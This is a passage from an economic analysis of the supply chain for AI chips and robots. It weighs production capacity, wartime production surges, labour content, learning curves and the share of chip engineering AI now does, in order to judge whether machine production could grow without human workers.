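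Installed computing power grew 2.7-fold over the same period, so each packaged wafer carried perhaps 20 to 30 per cent more computing power. By this rough calculation, at least three quarters of the growth in 2025 came from higher production volume, compared with less than half in the estimate based on spending. Both estimates can be right if buyers got more wafer for their money. Blackwell chips are bigger than the H100, and their price did not rise in proportion. The calculation depends on the midpoints of uncertain capacity estimates, but it suggests that growth in performance per dollar overstates how much more computing power engineers got from each unit of factory capacity in 2025.

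In late 2024 and early 2025 the four designers' AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, so very little of the extra packaging can have come from other products. The designers could grow only as fast as TSMC installed new equipment. Their share has since fallen to 80 or 85 per cent because supply grew faster than their demand. This growth therefore depended on construction and the labour it required.

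Memory made up a little over half of the designers' component spending in 2024, or about $12 billion. Their spending on it rose by about $20 billion in 2025, to about 2.7 times the 2024 level. Micron estimates that the world market for high-bandwidth memory grew 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion, so the designers' share of it must have risen from about two thirds to about nine tenths. In proportional terms, about two thirds of the growth in their purchases came from the bigger market and the rest from their larger share of it.

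The customers who lost out were mostly Chinese. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to China in December 2024, before new American export controls closed that market. Putting memory into an American AI chip instead of a Chinese one raises American output but adds little to the world total. A forecaster who looked only at Nvidia and Google would therefore overestimate how fast the world can make AI chips.

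The memory makers also produce ordinary memory for phones and computers, so sales of high-bandwidth memory don't show how much of the new capacity they built and how much they converted. All three are now effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Such payments would be outside support for the growth in memory production.

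Of all the inputs to AI chips, logic has the most capacity that AI could take from other products. The four designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025, and phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the rest. An AI company can get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, without waiting for a new plant. If the designers took every wafer, they could increase their supply about eightfold, or three doublings. This would take about three years at the rate that packaging grew between 2024 and 2025. Prices would rise long before the designers had taken every wafer, and once they had, AI chip production could grow only as fast as new logic plants came into operation. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious constraint within a few years, as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's more advanced 3-nanometre process.

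### Demand surges

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would jump, and past trends would no longer apply. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was high. Denain and Rivière looked for more extreme cases, mostly from wartime, and compared the growth of yearly production before and after each shock. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

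| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65-fold | 4.7 times | 5 months |
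| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7-fold | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 times | 30 months |

In the cases judged most comparable to robots, growth accelerated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber production accelerated far more because it started from almost nothing, and even with enormous government funding and wartime urgency, it took four years to become an industry. Ukrainian drone makers started in workshops rather than proper factories and reached more than 2 million drones a year.

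Denain and Rivière multiply the current annual growth of each type of robot by the acceleration. Quadruped production now grows 2.3-fold a year, so a shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, with a doubling time of five to eight months. For drones, wheeled robots and arms they give doubling times of 10 to 16 months, although the same calculation gives about 20 months for arms at the low end of the acceleration. The method works less well for humanoids, because multiplying their current growth by 2.2 would mean nearly nine times as many robots every year. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that humanoid growth slows before the shock arrives. If production is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, three years of accelerated growth would bring it to between 10 and 30 million a year.

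A bottom-up estimate, based on how quickly companies could build factories and expand the supply of gears, was lower, at 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, with 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. Most of the first year would go into building capacity, which leaves only about two years of full growth. Wartime growth rates are averages over several years, so they are a poor guide to the first months of a surge.

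It is hard to say whether wartime production growth underestimates or overestimates how fast robot production could grow. A robot that could replace a manual worker would be worth far more to the economy than a tank, so companies would have more money and more reason to remove obstacles. But a government at war can order a car maker to build aircraft. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and they leave robots that build robots for later work.

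### Liberty ships

Economists have studied the wartime surge in Liberty ship production closely enough to separate its causes. Between 1941 and 1945, American shipyards built about 2,700 of these cargo vessels to one standard design. The first took about eight months to build. By 1943 the average was around six weeks, and the labour per ship had fallen from over a million hours to about half that.

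In 1945 Allan Searle, a government statistician, calculated that each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had completed, the hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent. Economists came to treat the Liberty ships as a classic case of learning by doing, in which people produce more simply because they have had more practice. But the yards were also acquiring cranes, welding equipment and assembly halls, and better equipment saves labour too. To tell the two apart, researchers can fit an equation such as

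Q = A × L^α × K^β × E^γ,

where Q is a yard's output, L the hours worked, K its equipment and E its experience, measured by the ships it has already finished. A is a constant, and the exponents α, β and γ give the percentage by which output rises when hours, equipment or experience rises by 1 per cent. If a researcher has no data on equipment and leaves K out, experience gets the credit for the cranes, because both increased together.

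Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) filled this gap with investment records from the US National Archives. Many yards started building ships before the yards themselves were finished, so equipment per worker kept rising for much of the programme. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of learning by about half. Part of the remaining gain came from lower quality, since many of the hastily welded hulls later cracked. Production statistics still count a ship with a cracked hull as one ship, just as they count a robot that soon needs repair as one robot.

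Suppose a shipyard increases its output eightfold, which is three doublings, while the hours of work per ship fall by half. The yard then needs four times as many hours of work, so two of the three doublings come from hiring. The third comes from higher productivity, and if Thompson's result applies, new equipment accounts for about half of it and learning for the rest. Someone who saw only the number of ships might attribute all three doublings to improving technology.

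We can't infer from any of the three contributions how fast the equipment could have multiplied on its own. The yards hired their workers from farms, shops and other industries. They bought their cranes and steel from suppliers whose labour and machinery do not appear in the yards' accounts. The learning was mostly knowledge and skill gained by the people who planned and welded the ships. A fully automated shipyard might learn faster, because one robot could pass an improved method to all the others, but it would need robots to replace every welder before it could build anything.

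Wartime production surges provide evidence about physical limits. They show that factories can be built, and can produce complicated machines, fast enough for production to double in well under a year. If an automated system grew more slowly than that, the time needed to pour concrete or weld steel would be only part of the explanation. The cost of the machines relative to what they produce would also matter, and a war economy can ignore that cost for as long as the rest of the country pays it.

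The rest of the economy could not expand nearly as fast. While tank production was growing more than fourfold a year, total American output never grew by as much as 20 per cent in a year, according to the official national accounts, and much of that growth came from putting unemployed people to work. Production of tanks, aircraft and ships could grow so quickly because it drew on steel, car factories and workers that the country already had.

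## Labour accounts: the human work in a robot or a chip

A robot maker's payroll, like a Liberty shipyard's, leaves out the people who work for its suppliers. The company pays their wages only indirectly, through the price of parts. Labour content measures all the human work in a product, including the work done by suppliers and their suppliers.

Suppose three industries divide up every $100 of sales like this:

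| | Labour | Capital | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | $20 | $20 | $60 of parts |
| Parts makers | $30 | $20 | $50 of materials |
| Materials producers | $25 | $35 | $40 of materials from one another |

When a customer pays $100 for a robot, $20 goes to the robot maker's own workers. The parts makers receive $60 and pay $18 of it in wages. They spend another $30 on materials, of which $7.50 becomes wages. The materials producers also buy from one another, since a steelworks needs ore and a mine needs steel, and these purchases add $3 in wages, then $1.20, then $0.48, and so on. Wages at the materials stage total $12.50. Total labour is therefore $50.50, about two and a half times the robot maker's own wage bill.

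The economist Wassily Leontief found a way to add up the whole chain at once:

total labour content = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹

Here ℓ is a row listing each industry's own wages per dollar of sales (0.20, 0.30 and 0.25). A is a table in which each column lists what one industry buys from all the others per dollar of its sales, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, where the terms represent the product itself, the supplies that go into it, the supplies for those supplies, and so on. For each dollar of robots, it gives $1 of output from the robot maker, $0.60 from the parts makers and $0.50 from the materials producers. Multiplying each output by that industry's wages per dollar and adding the results gives 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.125 = 0.505.

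The three outputs add up to $2.10. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, interpret this sum, the output multiplier, as the average number of steps from the final product back to a household that supplied labour or another basic input. The multiplier tends to be higher in manufacturing than in services, and in 1995 it was higher in China than in the United States. The wage bills of companies that now build humanoids in China, such as AgiBot and UBTech, may therefore be an especially poor guide to the total human work behind their robots.

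Suppliers' improvements also lower prices further along the supply chain. In data for 35 industries in 40 countries, McNerney and colleagues found that the average industry's prices fell relative to wages by 1.06 per cent a year because of its own progress and by 1.65 per cent because its inputs became cheaper. If robots follow this pattern, much of the fall in their price, and of the resulting extra sales, comes from people whom the robot makers do not employ.

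In the example, dividing the robot maker's wages by its value added instead of its sales would give nearly the right answer. Value added is what a company has left after paying for its purchases. The robot maker has $40 left and pays half of it in wages, close to the 50.5 per cent for the whole chain. The two shares are close only because the parts makers' higher share, 60 per cent, offsets the materials producers' 42 per cent. If a company has unusual suppliers, its labour share could be far from the average for its chain.

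### The work inside the machines

The other $49.50 goes to the owners of capital. Some of it is profit, but some pays to replace worn-out machine tools and buildings, and people made those too. Suppose half of it goes on replacements, and these have the same labour content, x, as the robot. Then

x = 0.505 + 0.5 × 0.495x,

which gives an x of 0.67. If all of the capital income went on replacements, x would be 1, and every dollar would eventually become somebody's wages. Two correct calculations for the same robot can therefore give 50 and 67 per cent, depending on whether they include the upkeep of the factories. For the question of how fast machines could multiply alone, the higher figure is more relevant, because an automated system would have to replace its own equipment.

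Designs and software cause a similar problem. National accounts treat them as capital, so payments for using a design count as capital income even though engineers once earned wages for drawing it.

### Labour in American capital goods

Samuels and Senel (2026), in *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, applied Leontief's method to everything the United States buys. Their investment category, which covers equipment, buildings and software, is the closest to robots and AI chips. On average between 1997 and 2023, 25.0 per cent of investment spending went to American workers with a college degree and 27.7 per cent to those without one. Capital received 29 per cent, and imports made up the remaining 18 per cent.

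American labour therefore accounted for about 53 per cent of the cost of new capital goods. Foreign workers helped to make the imports, so the full labour content must lie between 53 per cent, if the imports contained no labour, and 71 per cent, if they were entirely labour. Samuels and Senel estimated that if all American imports were produced at home, labour would make up about 55 per cent of the domestic value added. Applying that share to the imported part gives a total labour content of about 63 per cent. This figure is approximate because other countries use different methods and American imports include many consumer goods.

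Capital goods, which machines would have to make to multiply, are more labour-intensive than much of what consumers buy. Excluding imports, labour received 64 per cent of the value of investment and 54 per cent of the value of consumption. The difference may be due to housing, which counts as consumption and where most of the money goes to owners.

Over a quarter of a century, the share of investment spending that went to workers without a degree fell from a high of 35 per cent to a low of about 24, while the share for graduates rose from a low of 21 per cent to a high of 30. These changes largely cancel out, which suggests that automation did more to replace non-graduates with graduates than to reduce labour's total share.

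### Jobs per million dollars

Job counts show how the work is divided between an industry and its suppliers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* (2019) estimates how many jobs $1 million of final sales supports. The totals and percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Industry | Jobs in the industry | Jobs at suppliers | Total | Share in the industry itself |
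|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 7.2 | 39% |
| Engines, turbines and power transmission | 1.75 | 4.83 | 6.6 | 27% |
| Electrical equipment | 3.35 | 3.94 | 7.3 | 46% |
| Semiconductors and other components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 5.7 | 52% |
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 10.3 | 53% |
| Metal ore mining | 1.17 | 3.73 | 4.9 | 24% |
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 5.3 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 5.2 | 10% |

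Car makers have the highest ratio of supplier jobs to their own jobs, at more than nine to one. If humanoid production comes to resemble car production, an assembly hall with very few workers could still depend on a large workforce elsewhere. Construction has the highest total labour per dollar, so building the new factories and data centres needed for a rapid expansion takes more labour per dollar than making the machines inside them.

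Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because the suppliers of industrial machinery include mines and power stations. The table leaves out what the Economic Policy Institute calls induced jobs, which exist because workers spend their wages in restaurants and shops. Durable goods manufacturing has 11.6 induced jobs per million dollars, compared with 6.7 jobs of all other kinds, but a robot factory without human workers would not need the induced jobs.

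If each job cost employers $80,000 to $90,000 a year, the 7.2 jobs in industrial machinery would cost 58 to 65 per cent of sales. This is roughly in line with the 63 per cent for capital goods in general, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The Economic Policy Institute includes the people who replace worn-out equipment. It assumes that an industry's entire capital income pays for replacements, which overestimates supplier jobs in very profitable industries.

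The job counts also imply how much labour the humanoid trend would require. Suppose a humanoid sells for $50,000 and takes as much labour per dollar as American industrial machinery. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would then have needed about 5,800 workers, including those at suppliers. The 75 million humanoids that the trend implies for 2031 would need 27 million workers, about a sixth the size of the American workforce. At $10,000 per robot, they would still need more than 5 million.

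The underlying data come from employment tables published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau removed the current tables on 6 February 2026 because errors in the value-added figures might have affected them, according to its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. It planned to publish new ones with its next forecasts, and its *Employment Projections* (2026) came out on 27 August. The Economic Policy Institute used an earlier edition of the tables, and wages have risen since, so $1 million now pays for fewer jobs than the Institute's figures show.

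Imports are a bigger difficulty for chips. The Bureau's older *Employment Requirements Matrix* came in two versions. One covers only domestic production, so it leaves out foreign workers. The other covers all production but treats imports as if Americans had made them by American methods. An AI chip may be designed in California, with its logic made in Taiwan and its memory in Korea, and neither version counts the Taiwanese and Korean workers who made it.

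### Profit in the price of a chip

A high profit margin makes a product look less dependent on labour than it is. Samuels and Senel assume that everything an industry earns beyond its purchases goes to either labour or capital, so they count any monopoly profit as part of capital's share. This may not matter much for most industries, but it does for AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, and that the four main designers spent $52 billion on logic, memory and packaging. These components therefore made up about 27 per cent of the price. If labour were 60 per cent of the cost of components, it would account for 16 per cent of what buyers paid. The designers' own staff would add to that share, but much of the rest of the price is profit.

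If competition halved the price of the chips, labour's share of the components' price would double from 16 to 32 per cent, with the same people doing the same work. A forecaster who saw only the 16 per cent figure might think that chip production needed almost no people. Wages as a share of production cost, or hours of work per chip, are better measures of how much production depends on people.

### When land was the constraint

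Before the Industrial Revolution, land held back the English economy much as a shortage of workers holds back economies today. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, measured how this changed, using a production function

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β),

where Y is output, A productivity, Z land, K capital and L labour. The exponent α shows how strongly output depends on land: 1 per cent more land would raise output by α per cent. Since England could not make more land, a high α meant that extra workers and tools added less and less.

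They estimated α partly from the Black Death. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land to work with. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. The resulting α of 0.54 means that doubling both workers and capital would have raised output by only 38 per cent.

After 1760 England's population and capital grew very quickly, but land rents rose only modestly. If farms and factories had needed land as much as before, competition for it would have driven rents much higher. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that α fell to 0.29 by 1860, when the same doubling would have raised output by 64 per cent.

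They attribute the change mainly to coal and the steam engine. Earlier sources of energy had needed land, as pasture for horses, crops for workers and forests for firewood. Energy consumption in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, but without coal it would have risen only from 85 to 146. Productivity appears to have grown by 16 per cent a decade in the early industrial period if α is held constant, but by only 5 per cent if α is allowed to fall. By this estimate, about two thirds of what looks like faster technical progress came from needing less land.

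### The labour share of the AI supply chain

Labour could now be the constraint that land once was, and AI and robots could relieve it as coal did. Growth would escape the labour constraint only if the AI sector, including robots, grew to make up most of the economy and its whole supply chain needed very little human work. Many forecasters track AI revenue and chip sales, which help show the sector's size. The labour share of the supply chain has received far less attention, but without it nobody can tell whether a data-centre boom is escaping the labour constraint or only drawing workers from elsewhere.

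In a production function like the English one, with a fixed number of workers and an exponent of 0.6 on labour, doubling all the machines raises output by 32 per cent. If the exponent falls to 0.1, doubling them raises output by 87 per cent, and the number of new machines can grow almost in proportion to the number already in use. A fall in the labour share of the AI supply chain over several years would be an early sign that current growth could continue without a matching increase in workers.

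Researchers could measure this share from present production, without predicting what AI will be able to do. They could also estimate it separately for software, chip design, chip plants, the machines in those plants, data-centre construction and power generation. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the whole chain yet. The American figures above suggest that labour makes up more than half the cost of ordinary capital goods, but AI chips are not ordinary capital goods, and a 26-year average does not show how the chain is changing now.

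Labour's share of the whole economy doesn't show how much human labour goes into making robots or chips. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) imagines that AI captures 85 per cent of all spending, while the remaining 15 per cent goes to things such as surgery, live performance and care for the elderly, where human work makes up at least 30 per cent of the price. Labour's share of the economy would then be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. Albrecht uses this to argue that demand for human labour is unlikely to vanish. But all of that labour could be outside the AI supply chain, in which case it would not slow robot production.

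The analogy with land has weaknesses. Coal replaced land mainly in one use, supplying energy, whereas people do thousands of different jobs in a chip's supply chain alone. Labour's share of income has also not fallen much in the 2020s, so there is little sign yet of a change like the one after 1760. That change was also slow compared with AI forecasts, since α took about a century to halve.

### Cheap tasks that stop production

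Even a perfect estimate of the labour share would not show how much production depends on people, because wages reflect what a task costs now, not what would happen if nobody did it. Bouscasse and colleagues similarly note that if land and labour are hard to substitute for each other, landowners' share of income is lower than α and so understates how much output depends on land.

The weak-link model that Jones and Tonetti use makes it possible to work out an example. Let M be the output of the tasks done by machines and H the output of the tasks done by people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output Y follows

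1/Y = 1/M + 1/H.

Suppose Y starts at 1 and people's tasks account for 1 per cent of costs. If the machines' output increases and the people's does not, the result is:

| Output of the machines' tasks | Total output | People's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1% |
| 10 times as much | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100 times as much | 50 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100% |

At first, people have almost no visible effect on growth. After the machines' output has grown a hundredfold (between six and seven doublings), people account for half of all costs, and even unlimited machine output could then only double the total. If all the people left at the start, H and total output would both be zero, even though wages had been only 1 per cent of costs. A small labour share can therefore mean either that people hardly matter or that machines are not yet plentiful enough for the shortage of people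 to show.

It would also be a mistake to infer faster growth from a falling labour share. If carrying and packing made up 40 per cent of a factory's costs and a robot learned to do both, the labour share could drop by 40 points within a few years without output growing any faster at first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American data.

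Automation can continue even while labour's share of income stays constant. Jones and Tonetti cite work by B. Jones and X. Liu in which automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while better machines for the tasks already automated lower it. The two effects can balance for a long time, which may be one reason labour's share of American capital goods has changed so little. Albrecht's comparison of American industries shows that those buying the most software relative to their size pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, against 55 per cent in those buying the least.

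To identify which workers are essential to production, researchers need to know what each worker does, whether a machine could do it at any price, and how soon output would stop if nobody did it. A wage bill shows only what labour costs, so researchers can't use it to tell whether production depends more on the person who sweeps a chip plant's floor or the person who resets its lithography machines.

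## Research records: the engineers behind better chips and cheaper robots

Part of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips, which engineers designed. Robot makers count units, so a better robot raises their growth figures only if it attracts more buyers. In both industries, an estimate of how fast machines could multiply without people has to account for who would do the engineering.

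### The research behind Moore's law

The longest record of this work concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares that steady pace with the research that sustained it. The researchers added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it was spent on laboratories and materials.

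This effective number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8 per cent a year, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed at about 0.35 per year. When Bloom and colleagues changed the rules for which firms' research to include, the increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone it was about 350-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

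Bloom and colleagues describe the pattern with the equation

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology, S the number of researchers, α a constant, and β a measure of how quickly further progress gets harder. For chips β is 0.2, which means that each doubling of the transistor count raises the research needed to maintain the pace by about 15 per cent. For the American economy as a whole β is above 3, and each doubling of productivity raises the research needed about tenfold. Chips are unusually easy to improve, and the industry hired so many researchers because demand for better chips kept growing.

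If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. The growth rate after t years would be 0.35/(1 + 0.07t), which gives the following results:

| Years since research effort stopped growing | Doubling time of transistor count | Increase in transistor count | Increase if research effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | none | none |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
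| 20 | 4.8 years | 80-fold | 1,100-fold |

The first doubling would take only about six weeks longer, so a forecaster might not notice the change for years. If all the researchers left, S would be zero and progress would end once the designs already under way were finished.

Hiring on this scale can't continue indefinitely. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. An industry whose research effort grows by 6.8 per cent a year therefore needs a rising share of the world's researchers, just as a fast-growing robot industry needs a rising share of the world's workers.

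### Learning curves

Robots have no comparable record of research effort, so forecasters rely on learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to cumulative output, the number of units ever made. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage every time cumulative output doubled. In symbols,

Y = aX^b,

where Y is the cost of one unit, X is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. Each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^b. If b is −1/3, that is 21 per cent, and three doublings halve the cost. Engineers trust the formula enough to apply it to products that hardly exist yet: *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it for the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

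According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright attributed the original curve to shop-floor workers gaining experience, using materials better and getting better tools. The curve was therefore largely a record of people learning. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that Wright also found that experience reduced material costs much less than labour costs.

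If output itself lowers costs, a government or company can make robots cheaper by ordering more of them. But costs could fall as output rises for other reasons. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes the possibility that high cumulative output shows a product is profitable, and that the prospect of profit attracts people to work on improving it. Lower prices also bring in more buyers, so falling costs may be the cause of rising output.

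Ordinary production data can't show whether a product's cost fell because of learning from production or because of outside progress. Suppose the cost falls at a rate m per year for reasons unrelated to output, while cumulative output X grows at a rate g. The cost is then proportional to X^(−m/g), a perfect learning curve, even though nobody learned anything from production. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, concludes that statistics cannot separate learning from outside progress in such cases, and that estimates of learning are usually too high. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that forecasts can't separate them either when output grows smoothly, because a learning curve and a simple time trend then give similar predictions.

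According to Epoch AI's figures, the price of computing power from AI chips halves every 21 months and the amount sold doubles every nine, so the price halves with every 2.3 doublings of output. That would be an ordinary learning curve for a manufactured product, but the same ratio could equally arise if engineering lowered the price while investment raised output, with no causal link between the two.

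The Second World War provides a better test because military needs determined how much American factories produced. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled 152 monthly records of labour productivity and the unit costs of more than 500 military products. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car continued to fall. Across the whole collection, about half of the decline in costs was associated with cumulative output and half with the passage of time.

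Production experience therefore seems to lower costs, but only by about half as much as a simple learning curve would suggest. Lafond and colleagues cannot tell whether this reduction came from practice on the assembly line or from research that expanded along with production. They cite a study of the chemical industry in which costs followed output most closely for products that had their own research projects. Research also seems to have mattered more than practice for solar panels. About 59 per cent of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012 came from research and development, 22 per cent from economies of scale, and only 7 per cent from improvements made during routine production.

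People did the learning, whether in the factory or the laboratory. Robots that run production lines might continue that learning on their own if it came mainly from practice, but if research mattered more, costs would stop falling unless AI could also replace the researchers.

### From learning curves to robot doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs in various industries. The last column of the table gives the equivalent fall in cost per doubling.

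| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, a population of robots that build robots will grow twice as fast. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

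The difference between one and five matters a great deal. Suppose the stock of machines starts out growing at 0.6 per year, and its growth rate doubles after every d doublings of the stock. In this model the stock becomes infinite after d/0.6 years, which is 1.7 years if d is 1 and 8.3 years if d is 5. If designs never improved, the stock would have grown less than threefold by the first date and about 150-fold by the second. Shortages of materials or energy would stop any real system long before it became infinite, but the calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on the learning curve.

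The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law count doublings of research effort, because Davidson and Hadshar took them from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, while the other rows count doublings of production. Chip production has grown much faster than chip research, so the 0.2 for Moore's law makes chips look far more exceptional than the 2.3 doublings of output calculated above. Davidson and Hadshar already treat Moore's law as an outlier, and their range of one to five doesn't depend on it.

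A more serious difficulty is that cheaper robots alone would hardly speed up the growth of an automated system. In the earlier example of an economy that manufactures its workers, robots make up only a sixteenth of the investment behind each unit of output, so halving their price raises the growth rate from 0.63 to 0.65 per year. To double the growth rate, the factories, machine tools and power stations would also have to cost half as much. The industries that build these are old, so doubling their cumulative output takes an enormous amount of production. Humanoid makers could double their cumulative output ten times, from about 50,000 robots to 50 million, without adding much to the total amount of steel and concrete ever produced.

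Faster doubling would also leave less time for learning. Suppose output doubles every five years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, half of it from experience and half from progress that comes with time, as in the wartime data. If output then doubles every year, each doubling brings only a fifth as much of that progress. Each doubling then cuts costs by about 12.5 per cent, and halving them takes five doublings instead of three. If that progress came from human engineers in other industries who had since stopped work, halving costs would take six doublings.

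AI could also learn faster than people did. Suppose it learned ten times as much from each robot as human engineers had, and took over when the cost was falling by 21 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. The next doubling would add ten times as much experience as all previous production, and the cost would fall by 55 per cent. The second doubling would cut it by 29 per cent and the third by 24, because each would add less relative to what AI already knew. A fixed advantage in learning therefore gives a large gain at the start, after which the decline per doubling moves back towards 21 per cent.

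The curve would stay steeper only if AI's advantage kept growing. That could happen if AI replaced trial and error with calculation in more and more parts of manufacturing. Engineers who understand why a bridge stands up can similarly build one at the first attempt, without the many failures that trial and error may involve. But a robot cannot cost less than the metal and energy in it, so a product close to that limit would stop getting cheaper no matter who designed it.

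### How much of the engineering AI does now

Chip layout is one of the areas where AI saves the most time. Nvidia must redraw 2,500 to 3,000 cells, the small standard blocks from which engineers assemble a chip, whenever it adopts a new manufacturing process. The company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and that an AI system called NVCell now does it overnight, running on a single chip. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that the resulting cells match or beat human designs in size, power use and speed. Another Nvidia system designed a circuit for adding numbers that is 25 per cent smaller than the one produced by standard design software.

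NVCell saves almost seven years of one engineer's work with each new process, but it doesn't necessarily make new chips arrive ten months sooner, because other teams work while the cells are being drawn and the longest stage is verification, when engineers check that the finished design works as intended. Nvidia first presented NVCell in 2021, and in 2026 Dally still thought that designing a whole graphics chip from a written request was a distant goal. The startup Verkoran has come closer with a much simpler chip. Its AI agents used a 219-word specification to design a processor about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The company tested the processor in simulation but did not manufacture it.

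AI does best where software can score a design automatically, according to Tom's Hardware. The design-software company Synopsys says customers have used its AI tool for more than 100 chips that went into production, and that their productivity more than tripled. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* states that AI produced layouts for three generations of Google's AI chips. These company statements show that the tools are in regular use, but not how much sooner any chip reached customers.

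Verification has sped up less. Two of the main checking programs run 1.5 times as fast on Nvidia's new processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). If engineers spend half of a twelve-month verification stage waiting for these programs, the stage would still take ten months. The speedup also comes from faster hardware, which does not replace the engineers who decide what to check.

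In June 2026 OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that took nine months from concept to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months as fast for a chip of this kind. That suggests OpenAI saved nine to fifteen months, but the company gives several reasons for this, including close cooperation between its hardware and software teams. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said AI made parts of the chip considerably smaller and took weeks off the schedule. It started from components engineers had already optimised, and he didn't think it had found anything human designers could not have found. If his estimate of weeks is right, AI accounts for only a small part of the time saved.

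AI has taken over more of the programming. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The code that matters most for computing capacity includes kernels, small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations, and compilers, which translate ordinary programs into instructions for the chip. An AI agent can run a new kernel and measure its speed within minutes, so it can try many versions. Google reported in 2025 that its agent AlphaEvolve had made one kernel used in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Better kernels let existing chips do more useful work, but they don't affect computing capacity measured by peak speed.

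AlphaEvolve also found rules within two days for deciding which data a chip should keep in its cache, a task that had previously taken people months, according to Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of Google's own account.

Software in chip plants has long adjusted machine settings based on measurements of earlier wafers. Engineers still develop the process and track down new defects, partly using knowledge that nobody has written down. Chip makers publish too little about this work to show how much of it AI now does.

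Robot makers increasingly train neural networks to control movement instead of programming each motion by hand. This saves programmers' time, but the networks often learn from demonstrations that people record by steering robots remotely, so some of the human work has moved from programmers to operators. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over physical tasks later than office work, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

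### Frozen designs and automated engineers

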